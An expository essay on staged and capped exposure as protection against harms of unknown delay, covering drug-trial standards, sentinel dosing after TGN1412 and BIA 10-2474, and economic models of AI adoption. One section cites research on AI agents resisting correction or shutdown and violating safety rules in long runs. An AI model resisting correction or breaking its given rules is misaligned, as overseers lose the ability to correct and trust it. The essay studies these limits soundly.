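# Staged and restricted exposure as protection against harms of unknown delay

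## Delayed harm and the four ways to limit exposure

Staged exposure means letting a small or closely watched group use a new product first, then widening its use in planned steps as longer-run evidence comes in. Drug regulators, vaccine researchers and surgeons who fit new implants practise some form of it because some harms take years to show. A test that ends before such a harm appears will miss it, however well the testers ran it.

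Harm latency is the time between exposure (contact with the product) and observable harm. Suppose a daily tablet for joint pain causes kidney failure in one in twenty patients, in the third year after their first dose. Stopping early does not help them, because the first few weeks of tablets do the damage. The company's trials last one year and nobody in them falls ill, so the regulator approves the tablet, and 200,000 new patients start taking it every year. By the end of its third year on sale, when the first cases have become hard to miss, 600,000 people have started, and about 30,000 of them are ill or will be.

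A bigger trial would not have helped, because a one-year trial would have found no cases whether it had 100 participants or 100,000. Researchers often add up exposure in person-years (people multiplied by years of use), which can hide this problem. Giving the tablet to 36,000 people for a month or to 1,000 people for three years adds up to 3,000 person-years either way, but only the second group could have revealed the harm. Trial participants reach their third year of use before any customer does, so they could have given some warning if anyone was still checking on them.

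### What an ordinary approval rests on

Drugs are approved on less long-run evidence than most patients would probably guess. In the mid-1990s the drug authorities and manufacturers of Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on a common standard, ICH E1, for drugs that people take for more than six months against conditions that do not threaten life. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) sets the total at about 1,500 people, many of them treated only briefly. Between 300 and 600 should have taken the drug for six months at the dose doctors will prescribe, and 100 for at least a year. Japan accepted totals as low as 500 because it required surveillance after launch, and in Europe a company could submit the one-year results after approval. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E1 Population exposure* entry still lists the standard as in effect.

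Trials of this size are good at finding common, early harms. They should characterise reactions that affect about 1% of patients within three months, and the six-month group should be large enough to show delayed reactions that affect 0.5% to 5%. Under the standard, they are not expected to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000. The one-year group supports a much weaker conclusion. If none of its 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true one-year rate is probably no higher than 3%, because at that rate a group of 100 would have no cases only about one time in twenty. Among a million users, 3% is 30,000 people. The figure covers only the first year, so a company that does no more than meet the standard has no evidence about the third.

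The drafters stopped there because the information available to them suggested that most adverse reactions first appear within a few months of starting treatment. They conceded that information on timing was incomplete and that the choice of 100 people was largely a judgement. Trials that last for months will mostly detect reactions that appear within months, so the pattern may partly reflect how long the trials lasted.

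ICH E1 makes an exception for drugs suspected of causing late harm, and calls for larger or longer studies of them. The suspicion can come from animal studies, experience with related drugs, or the way the drug behaves in the body. The exception should help when an earlier drug in the same family has caused late harm. It helps much less with a new kind of drug whose late effects did not show up in animal studies.

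*From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways* (Eichler, Baird and colleagues, 2015), written by a large group from regulators, insurers, patient organisations and drug companies, gives one argument against simply running longer trials. For any disease there is a period during which treatment can still do some good. If the number of new cases each year is steady, every year of delay means that one year's worth of patients miss that period, whether the disease runs its course in months or in decades. Some trials would also be absurdly long. A drug that delays Alzheimer's disease may have to be started 15 to 20 years before the first symptoms, and it is hard to see who would pay for a blinded trial of that length. And when the latency of a harm is unknown, no length of trial is clearly long enough.

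### Risk, uncertainty and the pipeline

An old drug that damages the liver of 1 in 10,000 users within a month carries a known chance of harm, which a doctor can weigh against the benefit. For the joint tablet on the day of its approval, nobody knows the rate of harm, the delay, or whether it does any harm at all. Decision theorists call the first case risk and the second uncertainty. *Risk, uncertainty and prophet* (Rakow, 2023) notes that this distinction is commonly credited to the economist Frank Knight's 1921 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) cautions that, strictly speaking, only dice, coins and similar devices offer fully known chances, so the difference in practice is one of degree. Cases range from a machine part whose long service record makes its failure rate almost fully known to a new part for which there is only an expert's guess.

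For slow harms, not knowing the delay is arguably worse than not knowing the rate. Recruiting more people can help estimate the rate, but someone who does not know the delay cannot tell how long a period without harm must last before it is evidence of safety.

Eichler and colleagues complain that public debate conflates risk with uncertainty. In their view, a drug's expected benefits must outweigh its expected harms under any approval system, and the only open question is how much uncertainty about those estimates a regulator should accept at the start. They consider extra uncertainty tolerable only temporarily and with an agreed plan to reduce it.

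Limiting exposure is a response to uncertainty in this sense. It reduces the number of people who take the tablet before anybody knows the risk, although each person who takes it still has a 1 in 20 chance of kidney failure. It also works without an estimate of the probability, because if 2,000 people take the tablet, it can injure at most 2,000, provided the harm stays with the people who took it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some standard engineering precautions in similar terms. For instance, building a bridge to carry two or three times its expected load guards against dangers to which nobody could assign a meaningful probability.

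Statisticians use the term "pipeline information" for results still to come from patients who have already joined a trial. Asikanius, Hofner and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical trials with interim analyses*, give the example of a trial that plans for 100 patients and measures the outcome 26 weeks after each one joins. When the researchers do an early analysis, 80 patients have joined and 60 have reached week 26. The other 20 are, by extension, the pipeline. They have had the treatment, but nobody can yet know how it turned out for them. The early analysis usually leaves out their results, except for deaths.

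In a trial like that, the pipeline is small and the researchers know exactly when it will empty. When a product on open sale causes a slow harm, the pipeline can be very large. If new users arrive at a steady rate, its size is that rate multiplied by the latency, which for the joint tablet is 200,000 a year times three years, or 600,000 people. A latency of ten years would make it two million. Halting sales stops the pipeline from growing but does not protect people already in it, at least where early doses have already determined whether they will be harmed. If the latency is unknown, the size of the pipeline is also unknown, because a patient who is healthy after four years may have escaped the harm or may still develop it two years later.

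### Four limits

A regulator, or a company acting on its own, can limit how many people use a product, who uses it, how long they use it, and under what conditions.

Limiting the number of people exposed limits how many can be harmed before a delayed harm appears. If only 5,000 people had taken the joint tablet in its first three years, about 250 of them would have suffered kidney failure, instead of 30,000. The limit can be calculated from how rare a harm one hopes to detect.

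Choosing who may use a product can serve two purposes. The first is to exclude the people it is most likely to hurt. Eichler and colleagues cite the HIV drug abacavir, which causes a dangerous hypersensitivity reaction in some patients. A genetic marker identifies those at high risk, so doctors can screen them out and everyone else can still benefit. Such screening is possible only after somebody has discovered the harm and found a marker for it. The second purpose, which applies to harms nobody has seen yet, is to start with the patients who have most to gain, because an unknown danger is more likely to be worth accepting for them. Adaptive licensing, which Eichler and colleagues defend, begins with a narrow group of this kind and widens or narrows the licence as data arrive.

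Limits on duration can apply to the patient's treatment (a single twelve-week course, say) or to the permission, which can lapse on a set date unless the regulator renews it. A short course protects people when the harm builds up with continued use. It would not have protected users of the joint tablet, because the first few weeks of use were enough to cause the harm.

Conditions are the most varied of the four. A regulator can require blood tests, a registry (a database that records everyone who receives the product and what happens to them), further studies with deadlines, or special certification for prescribers. Conditions matter because the other three limits do not by themselves produce any knowledge. If 5,000 people receive the joint tablet and nobody keeps track of them, there will be fewer injuries than without the ceiling, but they may be too scattered for anyone to connect with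 the tablet. The regulator would then lift the ceiling in year four because the tablet had no known harms, even though nobody had checked for them.

Many programmes set only one of these limits. An ordinary licence names the patients a drug is meant for, but in the conventional system, as Eichler and colleagues describe it, doctors have nearly complete freedom to prescribe it to others and no duty to collect evidence when they do. Conditional approval, which lets a company sell a drug before the usual evidence is complete, adds a duty to finish the studies but generally doesn't limit how fast sales can grow. Trials before approval restrict both numbers and duration, though largely for reasons of cost and practicality, and both restrictions end when the drug goes on sale.

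### The same gap in AI

Safety checks on AI systems have a limit like that of the one-year trial. A test or proof covers a certain number of steps, actions or hours, called the verified horizon, and supports no claim about what happens beyond it. Part of the difficulty is mathematical. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proved that no general procedure can decide, for every AI agent (a system that pursues a task through a series of actions), whether it will ever resist correction or shutdown. Such a procedure would also decide whether any given computer program eventually stops, which no program can do. The paper also showed that an efficient check exists for a fixed number of steps. In practice, horizons are short. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that monitoring an agent as it runs, the most mature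 way of enforcing safety rules, gives guarantees only for single steps or short sequences. Some failures appear only in longer runs. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents violated a safety rule they had received many turns earlier, and found a violation rate of 11.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with nobody trying to trick it.

The most ambitious plan for stronger guarantees is "guaranteed safe AI", which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes as having three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification, or bounds the chance that it does not, and issues a certificate that outsiders can audit. The guarantee holds relative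 to the world model, so errors in the model weaken it, especially over longer runs. In the paper's simple example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of the first *n* steps, so a system proved safe over those steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. The proof gives no figure for steps after the *n*th.

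Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an operator could run a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down into a safe state. This limits duration, as the twelve-week course does, and has the same weakness, because something the system does in its first week could still cause damage a year later. Their definition requires the world model to include all future effects that bear on the specification, but if a model could reliably predict slow harms, most of the problem would already be solved. A developer could also add the other limits by having fewer users, restricting who uses the system and for which tasks, and accepting a duty to keep monitoring it. In medicine, such limits are supposed to protect people during the years that no trial has covered. Can they do the same for an AI system after its verified horizon?

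## How many to expose and how fast to expand

How much a ceiling on numbers protects people is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a product harms a fraction r of its users, always at a time L after their first use. Once the first cases appear, doctors and regulators need a further time d to connect them with the product and halt it. If N(t) people have started using the product by time t after launch, then the number it has harmed by the time of the halt, counting those who do not know it yet, is

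r × N(L + d).

As with the joint tablet, this assumes that early use does the damage.

### What a cap buys

Suppose a product harms 1 in 1,000 users 24 months after they start using it, and the harm takes another six months to recognize. The product launches with 1,000 users, and the total doubles every six months. By month 30, after five doublings, 32,000 people have started using it, and about 32 of them have been or will be harmed. Only the 2,000 who started by month 6 have reached the 24-month point, so about two of those cases have occurred and the other 30 are still to come.

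Halting a product after only two cases would be a fast response. If recognition took a year instead of six months, the total would be 64, and if it took eighteen months, 128. Slower growth greatly reduces the harm. If the number of users had doubled once a year, about 5,700 people would have started by month 30, and the product would have harmed about six of them.

Suppose a regulator caps the number of users at 3,000 until the long-run results are known. The product harms about three people instead of 32, and the chance that at least one case turns up is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 95%. A cap of 300 reduces the expected number of injuries to 0.3, but the chance of seeing a case is only 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26%. About three times in four, all 300 users stay healthy and the regulator lifts the cap. The product then spreads much as it would have without a cap, but two and a half years later.

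The next table repeats the calculation for harms that are more or less common. Each cell gives the expected number of people harmed and the chance of at least one case.

| Cap | Harm affects 1 in 100 | Harm affects 1 in 1,000 | Harm affects 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 users | 3 (95%) | 0.3 (26%) | 0.03 (3%) |
| 3,000 users | 30 (over 99%) | 3 (95%) | 0.3 (26%) |
| 30,000 users | 300 (over 99%) | 30 (over 99%) | 3 (95%) |

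To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm, a regulator needs to expose about three divided by the harm's rate in users. If the regulator has guessed the rate correctly, about three of those users will be injured. But the guess may be wrong. If a regulator sets a cap of 3,000 users to detect a harm that affects 1 in 1,000, and the true rate is 1 in 100, about 30 users will be injured when exposing 300 would have been enough to reveal the harm.

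These figures make the cap look somewhat better than it is. In the example, the number of users takes nine or ten months to reach 3,000, so the last of them complete their 24 months around month 34. At month 30, the chance that a case has appeared is only 86%. With six months allowed for recognition, the cap has to stay in place until about month 40.

A single case is also unlikely to convince a regulator unless the injury is very unusual. If the regulator needs three cases, there is only a 58% chance that they will occur among 3,000 users, and a 95% chance requires about 6,300 users. Harm is even harder to detect when the illness is common. Suppose 1 person in 500 would develop the same condition within two years without the product. Among 3,000 users, the expected number of cases would be six without the product and nine with it, but chance alone would produce nine or more about 15% of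 the time. The regulator would then need a comparison group and a much larger cap, and would have to accept more injuries to detect the harm.

### Why more people cannot replace more time

If none of n people has been harmed, the true rate of harm is probably below 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. At any higher rate, seeing no cases would be surprising. The 3% bound for the 100 one-year patients in the ICH E1 standard is an example of this rule.

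The n in the rule must count only people watched long enough for cases to appear. Let r be the true rate and F the share of eventual cases that appear during the test. Among n people, the expected number of visible cases is n × r × F, so if none appear, the upper bound on r is about 3/(nF). If F is zero, as it was for the joint tablet in a one-year trial, the test gives no bound, however large n is.

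Real latencies vary from person to person, and a few cases may appear early. Exposing more people can then partly make up for a shorter test, but more of them will be harmed. A 95% chance of seeing at least one early case requires 3/(rF) people, of whom 3/F will eventually suffer the harm. If the rate r is again 1 in 1,000 and the fraction F of cases that appear in the first year is 1%, a one-year test would need 300,000 people and would injure about 300 of them. Following 3,000 people until all the cases had appeared would give the same chance of detection with about three injuries.

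The rule of three also helps decide how far to expand after a clean result. If n people have completed the full latency without a case, the highest plausible rate is about 3/n. Expanding to g times as many people therefore risks up to about 3g injuries, which is 30 for a tenfold step and six for a doubling. Expanding in smaller steps takes much longer, because the full latency must pass again at each step. With 30 months per step, going from 300 users to 300,000 takes seven and a half years in tenfold steps and 25 years by doubling. Few companies would accept a 25-year schedule, and few patients should want one for a useful drug.

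How long to keep a cap on exposure in place depends on the latency of the harm, so for an unknown harm the duration is a guess. The size of the cap does not depend on latency.

### Trials whose results come late

Sequential trials address a smaller version of this problem. Researchers look at the results at planned points and stop recruiting once the answer is clear, which exposes fewer people on average than a trial of fixed size. Hampson and Jennison (2013), in *Group sequential tests for delayed responses*, studied how this reduction changes when results arrive some time after treatment. With three analyses and immediate results, the best design needs about 30% fewer patients on average than a fixed trial. That reduction shrinks by about half when the delay equals a quarter of the time it takes to recruit everyone, because a large part of the planned total has already been treated by the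 first analysis.

Hampson and Jennison give the example of a stroke trial that measured patients' recovery after 90 days. The monitoring board recommended closing recruitment when 140 results were in, but another 89 patients had incomplete records, mostly because they had not yet reached day 90. In a second example, based on a cholesterol drug, the test statistic at the first analysis is 2.4, which passes the threshold of 2.3 for stopping with a positive result. Results from patients who had been treated but not yet measured then lower it to 2.1, leaving it unclear whether the drug worked. To avoid this problem, Hampson and Jennison plan for these later results from the start. The researchers stop recruiting at one threshold, wait for results from everyone already treated, and then judge the complete data against another threshold fixed in advance.

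In their worked design for a trial of that kind, the pipeline results never have more than about a 1% chance of overturning the decision made when recruitment stopped. The pipeline patients therefore add to exposure but contribute little to the answer. The exception is a borderline result. In a two-stage design where the delay is 30% of the recruitment time, if the early data only just reach the upper threshold and the treatment in fact does nothing, the pipeline results correct the mistake a little more than half the time.

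Researchers can shrink the pipeline by recruiting more slowly or by measuring something sooner. In a case that Hampson and Jennison cite, halving the recruitment rate and moving the measurement from week 26 to week 12 cut the pipeline from 208 patients to 48. They also show that an early marker can restore much of the lost saving if it correlates with the final outcome. For example, a trial on preventing bone fractures over five years can measure bone density after one year. Early markers are much less useful against unforeseen harms, because nobody has an early marker for them.

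In *A Bayesian decision-theoretic model of sequential experimentation with delayed response*, Chick, Forster and Pertile (2017) weigh the cost of a trial against the value of choosing the better treatment for future patients. They divide a trial into three phases: recruiting before any results arrive, recruiting while results come in, and waiting for the remaining results after recruitment has stopped. A trial that recruits quickly may never reach the middle phase. They cite a trial of drug-coated stents (tubes that hold an artery open) that enrolled 1,058 patients in about seven months and measured outcomes at one year. Recruitment ended before any one-year outcomes were available, so those outcomes could not have affected how many people received the stent.

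In their model, the delay that matters is the number of patients in the pipeline, which is 1,000 pairs in their illustration. With a delay of that size, the best plan for some prior beliefs about the treatment is to recruit a fixed number and wait, because learning along the way does not justify recruiting enough patients to get that far. When they halve the delay to 500 pairs, those cases disappear, and every trial worth running is best run sequentially. Halving the recruitment rate shrinks the pipeline as much as halving the wait does, but it also postpones the answer.

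Both papers are about finding which treatment works better, and in both, recruitment cannot restart once it has stopped. A regulator who caps exposure, by contrast, intends to resume expansion if the results are good. Dose-finding trials with late toxicity need their own methods.

### If society learns by waiting

Trial statisticians usually assume that people have to use a treatment before anyone can learn about it. Some economists studying AI have dropped that assumption, and the best speed of expansion depends heavily on whether it holds.

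Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns simply by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Society starts with an estimate μ of the chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it can strike at any time, at a constant rate λ, whether or not anybody is using the technology. Each year without a disaster is therefore good news, and the estimate falls according to

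dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

When a disaster strikes, each sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability at the time. A sector that has adopted the technology may be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt once its immediate gain exceeds its expected loss, which is the current chance of a disaster times the chance of being stuck times the cost of being stuck. Sectors with less to lose reach that point earlier, so the best path is gradual, typically slow at first and faster later.

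In a numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and its expected arrival, if it is coming, is 20 years away. Half of the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60. So when damages are large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, both because the damage grows with the technology's capability and because a few years' delay matters relatively little when future gains are very large. In sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

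With these numbers, their formula also implies that no sector should adopt for roughly the first 18 years in the slower case and nine in the faster one. One reason is that the two technologies start out equally productive, so early adopters would gain almost nothing. Another is that people would learn no more from a pilot than from waiting.

Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity, and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is in wide use. That seems plausible for disinformation, since a few users can demonstrate the problem. The argument fails for the joint tablet, whose effect on the kidneys would never have been discovered if nobody had taken it. The constant rate λ is also a problem for slow harms. In their example, 20 years without a disaster reduce the estimate from 20% to about 8%. If the disaster could not appear before year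 20, those years would provide no information and the estimate should still be 20%.

They also find that private firms adopt too quickly, because firms bear only part of the damage. A tax on use can correct this if it differs by sector. A uniform tax can slow adoption, but it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. As a cruder alternative, they propose keeping the most dangerous sectors out until a set date and leaving the rest free to choose. They prove that some rule of this kind is always better than no regulation, at least when sectors differ only in the damage they risk. Such a rule limits who is exposed and for how long, and the limit lapses after enough years without harm.

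### If society learns by using

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that a harm comes to light only through real use. In each of two periods, a planner acting for society chooses how widely to adopt the technology, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b per period. With probability μ the technology is harmful, and each unit then also causes damage d, which is greater than b. The planner discounts second-period results by a factor δ. If the technology is harmful and first-period adoption is x, a warning arrives before the second decision with probability x, so full adoption makes a warning certain.

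Take b = 1, d = 3, δ = 0.9 and a 30% chance of harm. The expected gain per unit in the first period is 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1. Suppose first that the planner can withdraw the technology completely after a warning. Full adoption then earns an expected 0.1 in the first period. In the second, it earns 1 if the technology is harmless, which has a 70% chance, and nothing otherwise, because the planner has withdrawn it. The discounted total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73. With no adoption at first, the planner learns nothing, adopts fully in the second period, and expects only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The payoff rises linearly with x, so full adoption in the first period is best.

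Full adoption remains worthwhile even for a planner who expects to lose by it at first. It pays as long as b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b is positive, which means

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

With these numbers the limit is 0.487, whereas without learning it would be b/d, or one third. Between these two values, the planner accepts a loss in the first period to learn.

If adoption is irreversible, whatever share the planner adopts in the first period stays in use in the second, warning or no warning. A warning is then useful only for the share 1 − x that has not yet adopted, and it arrives with probability x, so its value is proportional to x(1 − x). That product is largest at one half. Adding the immediate gain gives the best first-period level:

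x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / (2δμ(d − b)).

In this example, the planner should adopt 59.3% at first. The expected value falls from 0.73 to 0.28, which is still better than the 0.19 from adopting everything at once. At a 36% chance of harm, the planner expects to lose on every unit adopted in the first period, but should still adopt about 44%, solely to learn whether harm occurs.

Both formulas are different in the January 2024 draft of the paper. The first has d − δb in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 0.90, and the second gives 77%. The payoffs stated in the draft do not support either figure. For example, at a 60% chance of harm, the draft's first formula would favour full adoption, which would lose 0.44 under those payoffs. The errors do not affect the general argument. In the abstract of the version published in *Economic Policy*, Gans (2025) still concludes that learning by doing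 generally favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible.

Much of the case for speed depends on the warning arriving before the second decision. If it arrives later, the planner knows no more at that point than at the start. At a 30% chance of harm, full adoption is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 instead of 0.73, and being able to withdraw the technology adds nothing, because the planner has no reason to withdraw it. At a 40% chance of harm, full adoption is worth 0.34 with a timely warning but is a loss with a late one. At that level of risk, the planner should adopt only if the chance that full use produces a warning in time is above about 53%.

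Slow harms also undermine the argument in another way. Full adoption looks attractive in the reversible case because withdrawing the technology ends the damage. But withdrawing the joint tablet would not help people who have already taken it and whose harm has yet to appear, so adoption is partly irreversible even though anyone can stop taking the tablet at any time. In Gans's terms, a slow harm moves the problem towards the irreversible case and delays the warning, and both changes favour a smaller first step. How far AI releases can be reversed is a separate matter.

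Gans argues persuasively that testing without real use has limits. Laboratory tests can show a product's direct effects, but they may miss what happens once people change their behaviour in response. His example is a social media algorithm that looks innocuous in the short term but affects behaviour more broadly once a company deploys it. His practical advice is more cautious than the reversible case might suggest. In a magazine article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he accepts that AI is likely to have unintended consequences that are hard to reverse, and recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

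### If both are true

A slow harm can be detected only after people have used the product and time has passed. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning from both use and time. In the model, an AI company decides how far to scale up a technology, by developing it further or deploying it more widely, and can never scale it back down. The company gets information about whether the technology is good or bad as the scale grows and as time passes, and the two can interact. Koh and Sanguanmoo give the example of a side effect that becomes visible only after enough time. In that case, a large scale early on and a small scale later may together reveal less than a large scale later would.

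The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and possibly much more. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it ignores some of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains. The regulator does not know what the company knows or how skewed its incentives are. It can use taxes, bans, caps or any mixture, and it wants the policy that does best in the worst case.

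The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out the expansion path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. That path becomes a ceiling, which can move as the regulator learns more. The company pays nothing and can do as it likes while it stays below the ceiling.

Their first theorem shows that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit. In one possible case, the company knows nothing that the regulator does not, and the regulator can do no better than steer the technology directly. No policy can guarantee more than the result of doing so. The harder part of the proof shows that the speed limit never achieves less than this. When a company that likes risk more than society does stays below the limit, it has a reason, such as bad news or the prospect of learning more. If holding back is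 worth it to the company, it is worth at least as much to everyone else.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its policy. With many rules, the regulator would prefer a different rule once the company has acted, and a company that foresees this can exploit it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both has the best worst-case guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to rewrite it. They add that slower scaling gives people time to develop safeguards, and that their results still hold when the model includes this.

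Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also start from the regulator's ignorance, but propose something closer to a drug trial. A tax equal to the expected social harm fails in their model because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what they believe. Instead, the regulator first chooses between immediate release and a restricted test, and after a test it chooses between release and withdrawal. Gans notes of an earlier version of the paper that the test could be arbitrarily small. A very small test is reasonable for harms that show up in almost any use, but even a test on 300 people would, about three times in four, miss a harm that affects 1 user in 1,000.

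None of this determines where a regulator should set the limit, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that question open. They do suggest that, in hindsight, a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm. But three years without significant harm is decent evidence against harms that appear within months and only weak evidence against harms that take five years.

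In their model, what the regulator knows also depends on the current scale and date, but not on how long the technology has been at that scale. This suits a danger that appears once a technology is big enough and enough years have passed. It does not suit a drug, because the delay before harm appears starts separately for each patient. In the example, half of the 32,000 users at month 30 joined in the last six months, so they provide no evidence about the 24th month of use. A regulator who raises a cap in line with the number of people enrolled is therefore raising it too fast. The cap should instead depend on how many people have been using the product for at least L + d, which in the example is the original 1,000.

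## Spacing the first exposures in clinical trials

Volunteers in the first human trial of a new drug seldom all take it at once. Investigators typically divide healthy volunteers into groups of about eight, in which six receive the drug and two receive a placebo. One or two members of each group, known as sentinels, are dosed first. If they are still well after an observation interval, the others receive the same dose. After a longer interval and a review of the results, a new group starts on a higher dose.

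*First-In-Human Study to Assess the Pharmacokinetics and Safety of DS-6016a After Single Subcutaneous Injection* describes a trial with six dose levels. At each level, one sentinel participant received the drug and another received a placebo. The other six participants received their injections if there were no safety concerns within 24 hours. The investigators then monitored the whole group for 14 days before moving to the next dose level.

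Suppose one of those doses harms everyone who receives it. If the harm appears within a day, it affects one person. If it takes a week, it affects six, and if it takes three weeks, six more people have probably received an even higher dose by then. Choosing an interval therefore means guessing how long a harm would take to appear. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) cites industry advice to wait at least until the drug's concentration in the blood, or its effect, should have peaked. The working party thought it might be safer to wait until the concentration had fallen again, but a harm can also develop after the drug has left the blood.

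Groups this small can reveal only very common harms. If six people take a drug and none has a reaction, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 39%, by an exact version of the rule of three. The drugs in the two cases below harmed nearly everyone in the affected group, so a sentinel had a good chance of revealing the danger if the interval was long enough.

### TGN1412: ten minutes between volunteers

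TGN1412 was an antibody that directly stimulated T cells, which help to control the immune system. On 13 March 2006, a commercial trials unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave it to people for the first time. Six healthy men received 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, and two received saline. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that the infusions began at 8 a.m. and followed one another at ten-minute intervals.

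Five of the six men developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions. The last man received the drug at 9 a.m., about when the first could have been getting a headache. The men's blood pressure dropped after about four hours, and within 12 to 16 hours all six were critically ill, with lung injury and kidney failure. They all survived, though two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

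A gap of several hours between the first man and the second would probably have protected five of the six. A gap of one hour might not have been enough, because the staff would have had only one man's headache as a reason to stop the trial. After five hours, they would have had much clearer reasons. The protocol required at least 14 days of observation before the next dose level, so it allowed for slow reactions between dose levels but hardly at all between men in the same group.

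They had also considered the kind of reaction that occurred, a sudden release of inflammatory signalling molecules, and judged the risk to be low. According to the Royal Statistical Society, the British regulator's medical assessor did not query the spacing. The society's working party saw no compelling reason to treat such volunteers simultaneously, apart from speed, cost, convenience and more consistent measurements. One of its alternatives was to treat six pairs in turn, each with one person on the drug and one on placebo. With a day between pairs, that would take five days instead of about an hour. According to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, a British expert group similarly concluded that, for novel, higher-risk drugs, one person should receive the first dose while everyone else waits.

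### BIA 10-2474: harm on the fifth day

Ten years later, in Rennes, a trial with more cautious spacing also ended in disaster. It tested BIA 10-2474, which blocks an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. The Portuguese company Bial hoped the drug would treat pain. *Safety, Tolerability, and Pharmacokinetics of FAAH Inhibitor BIA 10-2474* (Rocha, Santos and colleagues, 2022) reports the full results. The trial began with single doses, starting at 0.25 mg, and a sentinel pair was dosed 24 hours before the rest of the first group. The plan was to stagger dosing within later groups only if safety concerns arose. Neither single doses of up to 100 mg nor ten daily doses of up to 20 mg caused serious reactions. By the end of 2015, 84 people had taken the drug.

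The next group started on 50 mg a day on 6 January 2016, and all its members took the drug at the same time. *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), written for France's medicines agency, ANSM, describes what followed. On the evening of 10 January, after the fifth dose, one volunteer went to hospital in a serious condition. The clinic did not at first suspect the drug, and at 8 the next morning the other five took their sixth dose without waiting for the results of the first volunteer's brain scan. Five of the six people on the drug developed neurological symptoms. The first to fall ill died, and two others still had symptoms when they left hospital.

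The committee concluded that the total dose caused the illness. The people who fell ill had taken 250 to 300 mg over five or six days, whereas nobody in the earlier groups had taken more than 200 mg in total. The committee suspected that the drug had built up in the brain until it passed a threshold. Rocha and colleagues, several of them Bial employees, disagree. They found that repeated dosing less than doubled the amount of drug in the blood, and argue that the earlier groups showed no sign that people would fall ill. But blood measurements cannot rule out a build-up in the brain, and the exact mechanism remains unknown.

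Watching a sentinel for 24 hours after one 50 mg dose would have revealed nothing. If a sentinel had completed the ten-day course before anyone else began, the trial would probably have harmed one person instead of five, although there was a one in six chance that the sentinel would have been the volunteer who stayed well. Waiting would have added ten days per dose level, or two months for the six planned levels. A sentinel who started just one day early would have fallen ill when the others had taken four doses, a total of 200 mg. That might have been little enough to spare them if the clinic had stopped dosing immediately.

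The committee also criticised the size of the last step. Earlier steps had doubled the daily dose, but this one multiplied it by 2.5, and the latest blood measurements available came from the 10 mg group. About 5 mg was enough to block the target enzyme almost completely in volunteers. The committee called for smaller steps at the top of the range, and suggested staggering volunteers in repeated-dose groups too.

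### What the 2017 guideline changed

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) covers the first human trials of a drug and other early trials. It replaced a 2007 version and took effect in February 2018. It extends the earlier guidance to protocols that combine single doses, repeated doses and other parts, as the Rennes trial's did. The agency now expects sentinels in every group, including repeated-dose groups, unless the investigators can justify leaving them out. The protocol must also set a maximum exposure, a maximum duration of dosing and a limit on how much the dose can rise between groups.

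The new stopping rules are much stricter than those in Rennes, where severe intolerance in four volunteers would have ended the trial. In trials with healthy volunteers, one serious reaction now halts dosing if the drug is at least possibly responsible. But someone still has to judge whether it is. The clinic in Rennes initially thought it was not, so the new rule might not have prevented the sixth dose.

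The agency says the observation interval should be "adequate", given how the drug behaves and how much remains uncertain, but does not set a length. The guideline also cannot ensure that late reactions appear in time to inform decisions about the dose. In one of its examples, investigators use 48 hours of data to decide whether to raise the dose, and a significant reaction then occurs on day seven. They can consider the reaction at the next review, but another group may have received the higher dose by then.

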